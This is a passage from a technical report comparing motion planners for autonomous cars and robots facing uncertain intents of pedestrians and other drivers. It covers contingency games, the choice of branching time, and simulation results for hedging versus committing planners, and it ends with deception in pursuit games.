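- h_θ(u_θ, v_θ) ≥ 0 for every θ. Each plan has to meet the safety and physical limits that belong to its own intent.
- All the plans u_θ have the same commands before the branching time, t_b.

In the pedestrian scene, the limits for "right" forbid the car to pass between the pedestrian and the right-hand side of the road, and the limits for "left" forbid it to pass on the left. A fixed plan would have to obey both sets of limits for five seconds. In a contingency game, only the part of the plan before the branch has to be safe under both sets, and each branch then has to obey only the limits for its own intent.

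The pedestrian has a planning problem too, or rather one for each intent:

v_θ minimises the pedestrian's own cost, given u_θ

The pedestrian knows which way they want to go, so there is no averaging here. A solution is a generalised Nash equilibrium between the car and every version of the pedestrian, where "generalised" means that one agent's plan also limits what the other is allowed to do.

The branching time t_b connects this planner to the two simpler ones. With t_b = 1, the plans share no commands, so the planner computes the ideal response to each intent separately. The car can carry out only one first command, so it still has to pick a plan, and picking the one for the most probable intent makes it a committing planner. With t_b at the end of the horizon, the plans never separate, which gives the fixed hedging plan. With t_b = 2, they share only the first command, which is the assumption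 behind QMDP.

When the belief falls between the extremes, it shapes the part of the plan that all the branches share. In one example from the study, the car assigns a higher probability to the pedestrian going left than right. It moves forward slowly, leaning towards the path it would take if the pedestrian goes left, and keeps a plan ready in case they go right.

The game simplifies how the car learns, because tracking exactly how each movement changes what the car learns would usually make the game too hard to solve. The car's belief stays fixed until the branching time and then jumps to certainty, whereas a real belief changes with each observation. Only the car is uncertain, and the pedestrian responds as if they knew the car's plan. The branching time also doesn't depend on what the car does, so the game doesn't account for the benefit of probing, such as edging forward to see whether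 the pedestrian yields.

### Estimating the branching time

The designer can't know in advance when a pedestrian's intent will become clear, but the car can estimate it from its own predictions. Peters and colleagues use entropy, a measure of how spread out a belief is:

H(b) = −Σ b(θ) · log b(θ)

H uses a logarithm whose base is the number of intents, so it is 1 when all intents are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. For each intent, the rule calculates how the belief would change if the pedestrian followed the predicted movement for that intent exactly, and records when H would fall to 0.25. It then uses the latest of these times. With two intents, an entropy of 0.25 means that one of them has a probability of about 0.96.

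The table uses the pedestrian from the earlier Bayes' rule example, with a belief of 0.7 in "right" and predicted steps of 0.2 metres to either side. It shows how many steps the car would have to observe for three values of σ, the spread of real movements around the predicted ones.

| σ | Steps needed if they go right | Steps needed if they go left | Length of the shared stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
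| 0.1 m | 1 | 1 | 0.2 s |
| 0.3 m | 3 | 5 | 1.0 s |
| 0.6 m | 11 | 18 | 3.6 s |

The less likely intent sets the branching time, because if the pedestrian turns left, the car needs enough evidence to outweigh its existing belief in "right". The estimate also depends heavily on σ. Setting σ too low makes the belief overconfident and makes the plan branch too early.

The rule takes little compute because it doesn't solve the game again along the imagined paths. It is also optimistic, since nobody follows a predicted path exactly. A lower entropy threshold makes the plan branch later and the car behave more cautiously. Peters and colleagues chose 0.25 after trying several values.

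Simulations by Mustafa and colleagues show the danger of branching too early. Their planner also branches but doesn't treat the other drivers as players in a game. At a T-junction, they ran 100 simulations for each branching time from 0.2 to 5 seconds. The highest risk in any run rose as the branching time got shorter, and at 2 seconds or less, the car could end up with no plan within its risk limit. But as the branching time approached 5 seconds, the car lost its speed advantage over one that followed a single fixed plan.

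They also compared the entropy rule with other ways of setting the time. With an "oracle" that used the moment the belief had actually settled, learned from an earlier run of the same scene, the car travelled 91.7 metres on average. It travelled 91.3 metres with a constant 2.4 seconds and 89.9 with the entropy rule. A sensible constant therefore did slightly better than the rule, which is a reason to test the rule against a few constants before adopting it. The rule can still be useful, because a constant that suits one junction may be too short for a slower or less predictable road user.

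Sometimes the car can't wait until the intent is clear. If it keeps its speed, a car 25 metres from the pedestrian has to start moving aside within half a second, although it won't know the intent for a full second. Bouzidi and colleagues calculate this deadline explicitly. For each predicted behaviour of the surrounding traffic, their planner works out a driving corridor, the set of positions the car could safely occupy at each moment. It then finds the last moment at which the car can still reach every corridor in its plan.

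In one intersection scene, the car needed 1.7 seconds to infer the other agent's intent confidently but could keep both corridors open for only 0.9 seconds. The planner replaced the more ambitious corridor with a slower one that left enough time. Without this step, it found no feasible plan. Over 100 simulated merges, the step raised the number of successes only from 94 to 96, so it probably matters only in a few difficult scenes.

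### Testing the game in simulation

Peters and colleagues first compared plans without carrying them out. For each of 70 pedestrian starting positions, they computed a plan for each branching time from 1 to 25 steps. On average, plans that branched at step 5 scored better on the planner's objective than plans that never branched. The difference was especially large when the pedestrian started in the middle of the road, because the pedestrian would have cleared the car's path by the time it arrived, whichever way they went. This is weak evidence on its own, since a plan with fewer shared commands has fewer restrictions and will nearly always score better before it is carried out.

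The stronger test let the car replan every 0.2 seconds for 6 seconds in two scenarios. One was the pedestrian scene. In the other, the car was trying to overtake a slower car on a highway, with more slow traffic ahead, and was uncertain whether the driver in front would change lanes. For each scenario, the researchers used 70 starting states, both possible intents, and five levels of noise in how closely people followed the predicted movement. The car always began by assigning equal probability to each intent.

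They compared six planners:

- a committing planner, which took the most probable intent at each step
- a planner that assumed everyone would keep their current velocity
- a hedging planner with one fixed plan for the whole horizon
- a contingency game with only the first command shared
- a contingency game with the entropy rule
- a contingency game with an oracle for the branching time

The four planners that used the whole belief failed in fewer than 1% of runs at every noise level, while the committing planner and the constant-velocity planner failed significantly more often. In the runs the paper illustrates, early observations pointed to the wrong intent. The committing planner acted on them and hit the other road user. The fixed hedging plan braked hard until the intent was clear, and the contingency game slowed less and stayed safe.

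The contingency games also had lower costs than the fixed hedging plan, but this advantage depended on the branching time. The entropy rule did better than sharing only the first command, and the oracle did better still.

Sharing a single command was enough to keep failures below 1%. In these two scenarios, most of the safety benefit came from making the first command acceptable under every intent. Sharing a longer stretch of the plan mainly made the driving more efficient. This may not hold for a heavier vehicle or a faster road, where undoing a bad command takes more than a fifth of a second.

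The simulated people also matched the planner's assumptions unusually well. They moved according to solutions to the same kind of game the planner was solving, and their real intent was always on its list. A person who hesitates, or who wants something the designer didn't think of, would be a harder test for all six planners. The results are therefore stronger evidence that contingency games work better than the alternatives than that they would have a 1% failure rate on a real road.

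### The cost of solving the game

A contingency game needs a full set of plans for every combination of the other agents' intents. The solver that Peters and colleagues used generally takes time proportional to the cube of the total size of these plans. Doubling the number of combinations therefore multiplies the computing time by about eight.

Methods from two 2025 papers substantially reduce this computation. *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) shows that under certain conditions a contingency game is a potential game. In a potential game, whenever an agent changes its plan, a single function changes by the same amount as that agent's cost. A planner can then minimise this function instead of solving several linked problems, and split the work between processors. The researchers timed both methods on an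 overtaking scene with one other car.

| Number of possible intents | Original contingency game | Potential-game method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.275 s | 0.006 s |
| 4 | 0.286 s | 0.009 s |
| 6 | 0.491 s | 0.014 s |
| 8 | 1.199 s | 0.042 s |
| 10 | 22.771 s | 0.059 s |

For a car that replans every 0.2 seconds, the original method is too slow even with two intents, while the new one handles ten with time to spare. The tests ran on a server with two large processors, so a car's own computer would probably be slower.

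The main condition is that the two agents assign the same penalty to coming too close to each other. This is reasonable for two similar cars but doubtful for a pedestrian and a car, or for a driver who expects everyone else to get out of the way.

The faster method also solves a slightly easier problem. It penalizes differences between the plans' first commands instead of requiring those commands to be identical, so they can differ slightly. It also treats collision avoidance as a penalty, weighted by the probability of the intent, so an unlikely intent no longer completely blocks its side of the road. This reduces the overcaution described above, but if the probability is low enough, the method can choose a plan that passes too close. A designer who switches to a faster solver of this kind should recheck the collision penalty rather than assume the car will behave as before.

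*Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* speeds up its solver in a similar way. The solver turns the constraints into penalties, which leaves fewer unknowns, and each calculation involves only the variables that directly affect one another. For a crossing scene from Peters and colleagues, with 25-step plans, it took 6 milliseconds on average, while the next fastest solver took 1.18 seconds. Its paths differed slightly from the reference solutions.

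The same paper explains where the list of intents comes from. A higher layer of the system holds long-term rules, such as "never be in region 1 at the same time as the other robot". In each situation, this layer works out what the other agents could do next and which goals and forbidden areas follow for the ego agent, then passes them to the contingency game. In a hardware test, a small wheeled robot that replanned 20 times a second had to enter a region that another robot was about to use. Without the contingency game, it drove straight in and broke the rule when the other robot arrived. With the game, it predicted the other robot's move, headed for a neighbouring region instead, and entered the original region soon after the other robot had left. This was a single recorded scenario, so it shows that the method can run on real hardware but not how often it succeeds.

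### Several agents, several branching times

A single branching time is awkward when the car has to deal with more than one person. Suppose the nearer of two pedestrians will reveal their intent in 1 second and the farther one in 3. If the plan branches after 1 second, it assumes the car will know the farther pedestrian's intent two seconds earlier than it will. If the plan branches after 3 seconds, the car spends two seconds not using what it has learned about the nearer one.

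Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026), in *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games*, let the plan branch several times. With two people and two possible intents each, there are four combinations, and the robot's first commands are the same for all four. Once the first person's intent is clear, two combinations remain, and they share commands until the second person's intent is also clear. The planner applies the entropy rule at each branching point, so the second branching time can depend on the first person's intent.

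The researchers extended the pedestrian scene of Peters and colleagues by adding a second person behind the first, who starts moving later. They ran 100 pairs of simulations, giving both planners the same starting positions, intents and noise. A run counted as a success if the robot passed both people in time without coming too close to either.

| | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both planners succeeded | 62 |
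| Only the planner with several branching times succeeded | 32 |
| Only the planner with one branching time succeeded | 4 |
| Neither succeeded | 2 |

The success rate therefore rose from 66% to 94%. In the 62 runs that both planners completed, using several branching times also lowered the average cost by 15% and the variation between successive commands by 26%. The smoother control is relevant to the reversals discussed earlier, because a plan that already allows for a later discovery needs less correction when it comes. But these 62 runs exclude every scene in which either planner failed, so they are probably the easier ones.

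The new planner took an average of 0.46 seconds to compute a plan, down from 1.72. It solves the combinations in parallel, then repeatedly adjusts their shared commands until they roughly agree. It is still too slow for the simulation's 0.2-second step. Both planners had to stop after eight rounds of adjustment. Lechardoy and colleagues attribute some of the new planner's failures to incomplete agreement, and the same limit may explain some of the failures of the planner with one branching time. The jump from 66% to 94% may therefore overstate the benefit of extra branches when more computation is available.

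Most of the remaining failures happened when the two people were close together and the second one moved late. Sometimes the robot had slowed so much for the first person that it could not get past the second, and sometimes the solver stopped before finding a safe plan.

In a larger test, the robot car overtook slower traffic among four other cars with two possible intents each, for 16 combinations. It completed the manoeuvre safely, but a typical plan took 2.14 seconds to compute. Planners with one branching time per agent can therefore represent a busy road, but they can't yet compute plans fast enough for driving without simplifying the game.

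### Branching without a game

Many branching planners plan against fixed predictions of what others will do instead of modeling the interaction as a game. This takes much less computation and is accurate enough when other people hardly react to the car. Cui and colleagues train a neural network to predict a small set of futures for the whole scene, chosen to require different responses from the car. The car then plans one short action that suits all of them, followed by a separate plan for each.

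Bouzidi and colleagues compared several such planners in 100 simulated merges into traffic. The planners all used the same neural network to predict what the other cars would do.

| Planner | Merged | Gave up | Collided | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely prediction only | 87 | 7 | 6 | 36 ms |
| One fixed plan for the four most likely predictions | 87 | 13 | 0 | 64 ms |
| Branching plan for the four most likely predictions | 92 | 7 | 1 | 233 ms |
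| Branching plan with two driving corridors | 96 | 4 | 0 | 64 ms |

Committing and full-horizon hedging succeeded equally often but failed in different ways. The committing planner collided six times, while the hedging planner never collided but gave up almost twice as often. Branching reduced both problems. With only 100 runs, the difference between 92 and 96 successes could be chance, but the difference in computing time is large. The planner in the last row saves time by merging corridors that mostly overlap and keeping only their common part, so each branch remains safe for all the predictions merged into it. Adding a third corridor brought no further successes.

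*Contingencies from Observations* (Rhinehart, He and colleagues, 2021) presents a planner that produces a rule for responding at every step to what the other drivers have done so far. The plan can branch at any moment, so no branching time has to be chosen. The main example is a left turn across oncoming traffic. The best fixed plan is to wait outside the junction until the oncoming car has gone, even if its driver would have yielded. A plan that can respond to the driver can sometimes turn first. Planners without contingencies failed on the simulated driving tasks, though the researchers had chosen tasks that call for contingencies.

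The rule comes from a neural network trained on recorded behaviour. Mustafa and colleagues object that learned contingency planners are hard to interpret and to tune. An explicit branching time is a cruder description of how a driver learns what others intend, but after a near miss an engineer can read it from a log and check whether it was set too early, before the other driver's intent was clear.

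## How the planners compare in simulated traffic

Few driving studies hold the scene and the belief fixed and vary only how the planner uses that belief. The closest is a set of 1,500 simulated intersection trials in which Jain and colleagues gave a hedging planner and a committing planner the same learned posterior. *Auto-Encoding Bayesian Inverse Games* (Liu, Peters and colleagues, 2024) had already reported these trials with all their collision rates. Jain and colleagues' 2026 article repeats them and adds experiments with camera images.

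### Two planners with the same posterior

In each trial, the ego car approaches an intersection while an oncoming driver either turns left or goes straight, with equal probability. The ego car starts at a random point in its lane, so either car may arrive first. A neural network estimates the other driver's destination from the last 15 steps of both cars' positions and headings. It learned from 560 simulated encounters, without labels for the other driver's destination.

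The researchers compared five planners with a sixth that knew the other driver's destination:

- The hedging planner minimises the expected cost over two likely destinations, using the contingency-game solver of Peters and colleagues.
- The MAP planner takes the most probable destination from the same posterior.
- The maximum-likelihood planner ignores the posterior and searches for the destination that best explains the observed movement, starting from a random guess.
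- A second maximum-likelihood planner starts its search from a guess drawn from the learned prior.
- The fixed-guess planner draws one destination from the learned prior and never changes it.

The table shows how often each planner collided when the other driver turned left. The papers give only percentages, but these match whole numbers of collisions in 129 and 580 trials. The collision counts are in brackets.

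| Planner | Other driver arrives first (129 trials) | Ego car arrives first (580 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | 0.0% (0) | 0.86% (5) |
| MAP | 0.78% (1) | 2.24% (13) |
| Maximum likelihood, random start | 17.05% (22) | 7.59% (44) |
| Maximum likelihood, start from prior | 16.28% (21) | 6.03% (35) |
| Fixed guess | 17.83% (23) | 7.59% (44) |

The researchers counted a collision whenever the gap between the cars was smaller than the smallest gap in any trial with the informed planner, so a collision doesn't necessarily mean that the cars touched. The informed planner therefore has a rate of zero by definition, and the threshold depends entirely on its single closest pass. The differences between planners are more meaningful than the rates themselves.

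The hedging planner and the MAP planner differed by very few collisions. When the other driver arrived first, they differed by one, and zero collisions in 129 trials is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. When the ego car arrived first, the collisions split 5 to 13. If the planners were equally safe, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten.

If both planners faced the same starting positions, a better test would count only the trials in which one collided and the other didn't. If the hedging planner's five collisions all happened in trials where the MAP planner also collided, that would leave eight trials in which only the MAP planner collided. Chance would produce such a result less than one time in a hundred. The published percentages don't show how many trials ended in collisions for both planners, so the hedging planner is probably safer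 here, but by an uncertain amount.

### Most of the gain came from the posterior

Over all 709 left-turn trials, the randomly started maximum-likelihood planner collided 66 times, the MAP planner, which uses the most probable destination under the learned posterior, 14 times, and the hedging planner 5 times. Switching from maximum likelihood to MAP avoided 52 collisions, and hedging avoided another 9, so about 85% of the improvement came from a better estimate of intent. An engineer whose car still plans on a maximum-likelihood estimate should improve the estimate before replacing the planner.

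The maximum-likelihood planner did badly because its estimate is unreliable until the other car starts to turn. It did no better than the fixed guess, which was presumably wrong about half the time.

Starting the search from the learned prior helped only a little, because the search still moves towards whatever best fits the latest movements. The prior has to influence the estimate directly. The fixed-guess planner shows that the prior is also not enough without observations.

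However, the network learned from encounters generated the same way as the test trials, so its prior was about right for this intersection. The MAP and hedging planners would both lose some of their advantage at a junction where drivers turn left much more or less often than in the training data.

### When committing was more efficient

In the remaining 790 or so trials, the other driver went straight and staying safe was easy. The MAP planner had the lowest costs in these trials, while the hedging planner was overcautious in a few. The hedging planner also had slightly higher costs when a left-turning driver arrived first, because it gave way more readily.

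The MAP planner was less efficient than the hedging planner when the ego car reached the intersection before a left-turning driver. If the cars arrived almost together with the MAP planner in use, both sometimes accelerated and then had to brake. Liu and colleagues saw no such failures with the hedging planner.

The balance between these results depends on how often drivers turn left. Hedging avoided 9 collisions in 709 left turns. At a junction where only 5% of drivers turn left, that rate would mean about 6 avoided collisions per 10,000 encounters, and the hedging car would be unnecessarily cautious in the other 95%. But the MAP planner would also start with a very high probability that each driver was going straight, so it might react later to those who turned and collide with more of them. Trials with equally likely intents can't show which effect is larger.

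### Adding a camera

Jain and colleagues conducted their new experiments in CARLA, a driving simulator with realistic images. They ran the hedging planner 500 times with a posterior based only on the cars' movements, and 500 times with a posterior that also used an image of the other vehicle. In the first experiment, blue cars always turned left and red cars always went straight, so the colour worked like a turn signal.

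When a left-turning driver arrived first, the collision rate was 1.57% without the image and zero with it. The image was less informative in a second experiment, where it showed only whether the vehicle was a truck, which could not turn left, or a car, which might. The collision rate with left-turning cars fell from 1.73% to 0.58%. These percentages match drops of only two collisions in each experiment, from two to none and from three to one, so they are weak evidence that the camera made the car safer.

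The camera had a clearer effect on comfort. It let the car recognise a truck at once and drive straight on, whereas the hedging planner without a camera steered away from trucks that were never going to turn. A hedging planner can avoid this unnecessary steering only if it has better information.

Hedging also failed in one illustrated run. Without the image, the posterior stayed split between the two intents too long. By the time it settled on a left turn, the ego car was already passing aggressively on the right. The planner could no longer find a workable plan, and the car braked hard.

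Every run in these experiments used the hedging planner, so they don't show how much a camera would help a MAP planner.

### Changing lanes among drivers with unknown habits

The earlier freeway study by Sunberg and Kochenderfer concerns drivers' habits instead of their destinations. Each driver has eight such traits. The ego car has 1,000 metres to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway, with up to ten vehicles nearby.

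No crashes can happen in this simulation, because the other drivers always stop in time and the ego car can't choose an action that leads to a crash. A run instead counts as unsafe if any vehicle brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared or drives slower than 15 metres per second.

The study compares three planners: planning on the mean driver, QMDP, and a fuller method called POMCPOW, which allows for uncertainty that lasts beyond the first step of the plan. The researchers tested each planner with five weights on safety, using 5,000 simulated runs for each weight. They compared the whole trade-off between reaching the left lane and staying safe, so a planner couldn't look better just because its designer had tuned it to be more cautious.

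When the eight traits were unrelated, QMDP did much better than planning on the mean, and POMCPOW did much better than QMDP. All three fell well short of a planner that knew every driver's traits. When the traits were perfectly correlated, the three were almost equal and nearly matched the informed planner. A correlation of 0.75 gave results in between.

This is because some traits are easier to observe than others. A car can soon see how fast another driver likes to go, but it may never see how that driver reacts to someone cutting in. If fast drivers are also impolite and brake late, the car can infer those traits from speed. But if the traits are unrelated, the car remains uncertain about the ones that matter most for a lane change, so a planner that averages over the possibilities has an advantage.

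One overly cautious baseline also did badly. It treated every driver's traits as new random draws at each step, as if the car could never learn anything about them. It could be very safe, but it never reached the left lane in more than 80% of runs.

With unrelated traits, one increase in the weight on safety made unsafe runs more common for the planner that used the mean, although hard braking per kilometre fell. Sunberg and Kochenderfer suggest that the more cautious car stayed on the road longer, so there was more time for its inaccurate predictions to cause problems.

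When drivers' traits were unrelated, the other two planners estimated all eight traits, but the mean planner still estimated a single "aggressiveness" score for each driver, as it always did, because this worked better. This difference helped the mean planner, so the gap would probably have been larger if all three planners had used the same beliefs.

The researchers also tested what happens when the planner is wrong about the range of drivers on the road. All the methods did worse when drivers were more extreme than the planner assumed. When drivers were less extreme, the mistake hurt performance only slightly. If a designer is unsure how varied drivers are, it is therefore safer to assume too wide a range than too narrow a range.

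This study tests committing to the mean, not the mode. A preliminary version, *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants* (Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer, 2017), comes closer to testing the mode because its committing planner used the highest-weighted sample of each driver's traits. When the traits were unrelated, that planner did barely better than one that assumed every driver was average, while a planner that used the whole belief closed about half the gap to the informed planner. When the traits were perfectly correlated, both closed the gap completely.

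But the highest-weighted sample isn't necessarily the MAP estimate. At each update, the method redraws its samples in proportion to their weights, then reweights them using only the latest observation. The highest-weighted sample is therefore whichever redrawn sample best fits the last 0.75 seconds, and it may be far from the peak of the belief. The planner's poor results may come partly from this unstable estimate rather than from committing to a single one. This planner also had only 500 search iterations per step, while the planner that used the whole belief had 2,500.

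### What committing gains and loses in other tests

In simulations by Mustafa and colleagues, the committing planner was the fastest and the only one that collided. It acts on the most probable predicted movement, although they call it a maximum-likelihood planner. The table gives averages over 30 overtaking runs and 100 runs at a T-junction.

| Planner | Time to overtake | Collisions when overtaking | Distance covered at T-junction | Collisions at T-junction |
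|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committing | 3.71 s | 2.74% | 96.6 m | 3.94% |
| Branching, with updated belief | 3.84 s | 0% | 91.3 m | 0% |
| Branching, with the prediction model's own probabilities | 4.46 s | 0% | 85.6 m | 0% |
| One path safe against every prediction | Did not finish | 0% | 83.2 m | 0% |

The committing planner sometimes collided, but the collision rates don't reliably measure how often. A single collision in 30 runs would be 3.33%, and 100 runs can only give whole percentages.

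The planners also differ in more than their planning rule. The committing planner appears to take the most probable movement directly from the prediction model, while the main branching planner also updates its probabilities as it observes the other cars. The branching planner without updates is a fairer comparison. At the T-junction, it avoided the collisions but lost 11 metres of progress, compared with 5 metres for the version that updated its belief. As in the intersection trials, much of the benefit came from a better belief, though here the better belief made the car faster instead of safer.

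Rhinehart and colleagues found a similar pattern with their learned planners. An overconfident planner always reached its goal but sometimes drove unsafely, while an underconfident one usually reached its goal but took longer.

Benciolini, Wollherr and Leibold (2023), in *Non-Conservative Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles by Estimating Intentions of Dynamic Obstacles*, simulated a car behind a wobbling cyclist who might stay on the pavement or swerve into the road. They compared three ways of keeping clear of the cyclist. One considered only the most likely path, one gave every possible path an equally large safety area, and one gave more likely paths a larger area.

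When the cyclist swerved into the road, the car that considered only the most likely path needed emergency braking and steering. When the cyclist stayed on the pavement, the car that treated all paths equally never overtook, and its average cost was 60% higher than that of the car using areas based on probability. The researchers ran each case only once because the simulated cyclist always moved the same way, so the results are illustrations, not measured rates.

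The car that considered only the most likely path nearly hit the cyclist and made an emergency stop, yet its average cost was lower than that of the car that planned for several paths. The cost measured speed, lane position and control effort but not danger, so it did not reflect the near miss.

Benciolini and colleagues also found that listing too many intents can make a planner unsafe. When they replaced the cyclist's three possible paths with nine, several of them nearly identical, the probability of each path fell and the safety areas shrank with it. In one version, the car drove between the areas and never slowed down.

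A MAP planner's choice can also depend on how finely the designer divides the intents. Suppose the probability of turning left is 0.6 and of going straight is 0.4. If the designer splits "left" into three slightly different turns with a probability of 0.2 each, "straight" becomes the most probable intent and the planner commits to it. A planner that minimises the average cost is unaffected, because the three left turns still have a combined weight of 0.6. Designers should therefore merge near-identical intents before a planner picks the most likely one or uses probabilities to set safety margins.

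### A committing planner with wider margins

The most recent of these studies, *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (Xu, Park and colleagues, 2026), favours committing. Its planner deliberately plans for the most likely intent, and had no collisions in 100 simulated crossings of an intersection without traffic lights. A planner that limited collision probability directly in its optimisation collided in 10% of trials, and one that assumed the other car would keep its current velocity collided in 36%.

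Their planner calculates the probability of a collision if the other car follows its most likely intent. If this exceeds 1%, the planner treats the area the other car will cross as off limits, and the ego car waits in front of it. When two intents are almost equally likely, the other car's estimated position becomes more uncertain, which raises the calculated probability of a collision and makes the ego car more cautious.

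The most-likely rule can understate the risk from an unlikely but dangerous intent more than a probability-weighted sum does, although Xu and colleagues reject the sum because it can understate that risk. An intent with a probability of 0.05 and a 90% chance of a collision adds 0.045 to the weighted sum, more than four times the 1% limit, but the most-likely rule gives it no weight. The extra uncertainty about position only partly makes up for this, because it depends on how much the estimate of the other car's current position differs between intents, which may be very little before a turn begins.

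Much of the planner's safety probably comes from its general caution. It took 1.9 times as long as it would have on an empty road, compared with 1.2 times for the constant-velocity planner in the runs that planner completed. Also, its main decision is whether to go or wait, so changing that decision doesn't send the car from one side of the road to the other.

The rival planner with probability limits in its optimisation failed for a different reason. In 14% of its planning steps, the solver found no solution and the car repeated an earlier command, which led to collisions. This is good evidence for always having a workable plan available, but not evidence that committing is better than hedging. Testing that would require running the same system with the weighted sum in place of the most likely intent.

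Xu and colleagues also tested their planner on small wheeled robots in a square area 3 metres wide. It avoided a collision in all four runs they report, with a smallest gap of about 9 centimetres. In one run, the other robot zigzagged in a way that matched none of the listed intents, and the probabilities swung back and forth. The planner kept its safe area small until the other robot's path was clear, and the swings in belief did not lead to dangerous reversals in movement.

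*Predictive Control for Autonomous Driving with Uncertain, Multi-modal Predictions* (2023) also includes driving experiments on hardware. When the researchers lowered the probability that the vehicle in front would stay in its lane from 0.9 to 0.1, their planner gave more priority to a possible lane change. They compared it with another planner that considered several predictions, so these experiments don't show how a planner that commits to the most likely intent would have performed.

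### What the simulations leave out

Most simulated drivers behave much as the planner expects. The other driver in the intersection trials solved the same kind of game as the ego car, as did the simulated people in the contingency-game study. That driver also knew where the ego car wanted to go, whereas a real driver has to guess and may guess wrong. The cyclist in the study by Benciolini and colleagues is a partial exception, because the simulator used a different controller for the cyclist than the planner used in its predictions.

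Sunberg and Kochenderfer consider the driver models the main weakness of their study. Other researchers developed these models to simulate traffic flow, not how individual drivers react to a car cutting in. The models also leave out drivers' changing intentions, such as a plan to take the next exit. The freeway results are therefore better evidence about driving habits that vary by degree than about a choice between left and right.

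Many simulations also give the car unrealistically accurate perception. In the freeway simulation, the ego car knows the exact position and speed of every nearby vehicle. Xu and colleagues added noise to their simulated measurements, and their planner collided in 5 of 100 trials instead of none when it underestimated the error in the cars' positions. That difference is larger than the one between the hedging and MAP planners at the intersection, although the two studies define collisions differently. If a car often misjudges where others are, fixing that may prevent more collisions than changing how it plans.

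The intersection trials also have only one other vehicle, which is always in view. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, concludes that contingency planners are still difficult to run in real time in dense traffic where the car can't see everyone. A hedging planner may have to drop some intents or plan less often to keep up in such traffic, and the trials don't show how much of its advantage would remain.

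## When the other agent reacts to the planner

So far, this report has treated the other agent's movements as honest evidence of what they want. Even contingency games, which predict how a pedestrian will respond to the car, assume that the pedestrian isn't trying to mislead it, but an opponent might be. Cooperative people pose a different problem, because they may be waiting to see what the car does first.

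### A guarding game

Suppose a defender can guard only one of two gates, A or B, and an attacker will attack one of them. The defender loses nothing if the attacked gate is guarded; otherwise, the defender loses 3 at A or 2 at B.

Let p be the defender's belief that the attacker will go to A. Guarding A has an expected loss of 2 × (1 − p), and guarding B has an expected loss of 3 × p. The two are equal at p = 0.4, so a hedging defender guards A whenever p is above 0.4, while a committing defender guards A only when p is above 0.5.

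If the attacker's choice is fixed and the belief is sound, the hedging defender can't do better. But each rule always gives the same move for a given belief, so an attacker who knows the rule can steer the defender. Suppose the defender starts with even odds and assumes that an attacker steps towards B with probability 0.55 if heading for B and 0.45 if heading for A. After one step towards B, p is 0.45 and the committing defender moves to B. After three steps, p is 0.35 and the hedging defender moves there too. The attacker then turns back and takes A, and the defender loses 3. Hedging means the attacker has to feint for longer, but the feint still works.

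The defender can avoid this by choosing at random. If the defender guards A with probability q, the expected loss is 3 × (1 − q) from an attack on A and 2 × q from an attack on B. At q = 0.6 both are 1.2, so the attacker gains nothing from knowing the rule.

| Defender's rule | Highest expected loss an attacker can cause |
|---|---|
| Guard the likelier gate | 3 |
| Guard the gate with the lower expected loss | 3 |
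| Guard A with a probability equal to the belief p | Almost 3 |
| Always guard A | 2 |
| Guard A with probability 0.6 | 1.2 |

Weighting by probabilities therefore differs from randomising. A hedging defender uses the probabilities of the attacker's intents to pick one action, while a randomising defender assigns probabilities to its own actions, based on the losses at the two gates and regardless of its belief about the attacker's intent. Setting those probabilities to match the belief doesn't work either. If a long feint lowers p to 0.1, a defender who guards A one time in ten loses 2.7 on average when the attacker goes there. A worst-case rule that can't randomise always guards A.

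Randomising helps only if the attacker has to choose a gate before seeing where the defender went. An attacker who can watch the defender arrive and still switch gates will always take the unguarded one, so the defender should always guard A and accept a loss of 2.

### Attackers who hide their speed or goal

The feint succeeds because the defender wrongly assumes, when computing likelihoods, that attackers walk straight to their gate. If an attacker heading for A is as likely to start towards B as one heading for B, the first few steps have the same likelihood under both intents, and Bayes' rule leaves the defender's belief unchanged. A defender who expects feints should therefore learn little from movements that an attacker can easily reverse.

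Recent studies of pursuit look at agents that hide how fast they can move. *Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game* (Mahapatra, Jha and colleagues, 2025) simulates a fast pursuer that can't turn sharply and a slower evader that can. The pursuer uses the highest speed it has seen so far as a point estimate of the evader's top speed. In the paper's example, the evader can move at 0.3 times the pursuer's speed but starts at 0.2. The pursuer's best move against an evader limited to 0.2 is to turn towards it at once, but against one that can reach 0.3 it should first turn the other way to gain room. The evader speeds up once the pursuer has committed to the direct turn, and capture takes 20 seconds instead of 17.

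This trick provably fails from some starting positions. If the pursuer would turn the same way whatever speed it believed the evader had, an evader that moves slowly only lets the pursuer get closer. Deception can help an opponent only where changing the ego agent's belief changes its action. The earlier check for an action that serves several intents therefore also shows where a planner is open to deception. Assuming the fastest possible evader isn't a safe alternative, because from other positions the pursuer would then turn the wrong way against a slow evader.

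Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Deception in Reach-Avoid Game with Unknown Heterogeneous Attackers Speed Information*, study a game in which two attackers run for a boundary while one faster defender tries to catch both. This is harder than facing one attacker because the defender has to decide whom to chase first. The better order depends on the attackers' top speeds, but the defender knows only a minimum for each. Both attackers move at those minimum speeds, so the defender can't tell from watching them how much faster they could go.

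From some positions, the defender has to guess, because every direction it can take gives up a catch that would have been possible if the attackers had certain speeds. If those are the true speeds, the defender catches one attacker fewer than it could have. If they aren't, it gains nothing. The attackers take no risk, because they switch to full speed before the slow approach can hurt them. In numerical maps, such positions cover a substantial part of the area even when the attackers' true top speeds equal the known minimums, so the mere possibility of a sprint is enough to create the dilemma. The results show that an opponent can look for situations in which no first movement keeps every option open, but they don't compare hedging with committing, because the defender has no probabilities for the speeds.

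An opponent can also exploit what the ego agent doesn't know about its surroundings. In *Desensitization and Deception in Differential Games with Asymmetric Information*, Comandur, Vechalapu and colleagues (2024) study an evader who lures a pursuer towards a moving obstacle. Only the evader knows the obstacle's true speed, while the pursuer assumes a standard value. As a defence, they propose penalising paths on which a small error in that value could lead to a collision. This is a kind of hedging that doesn't need a probability for every possible speed.

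### Exploiting an opponent without becoming exploitable

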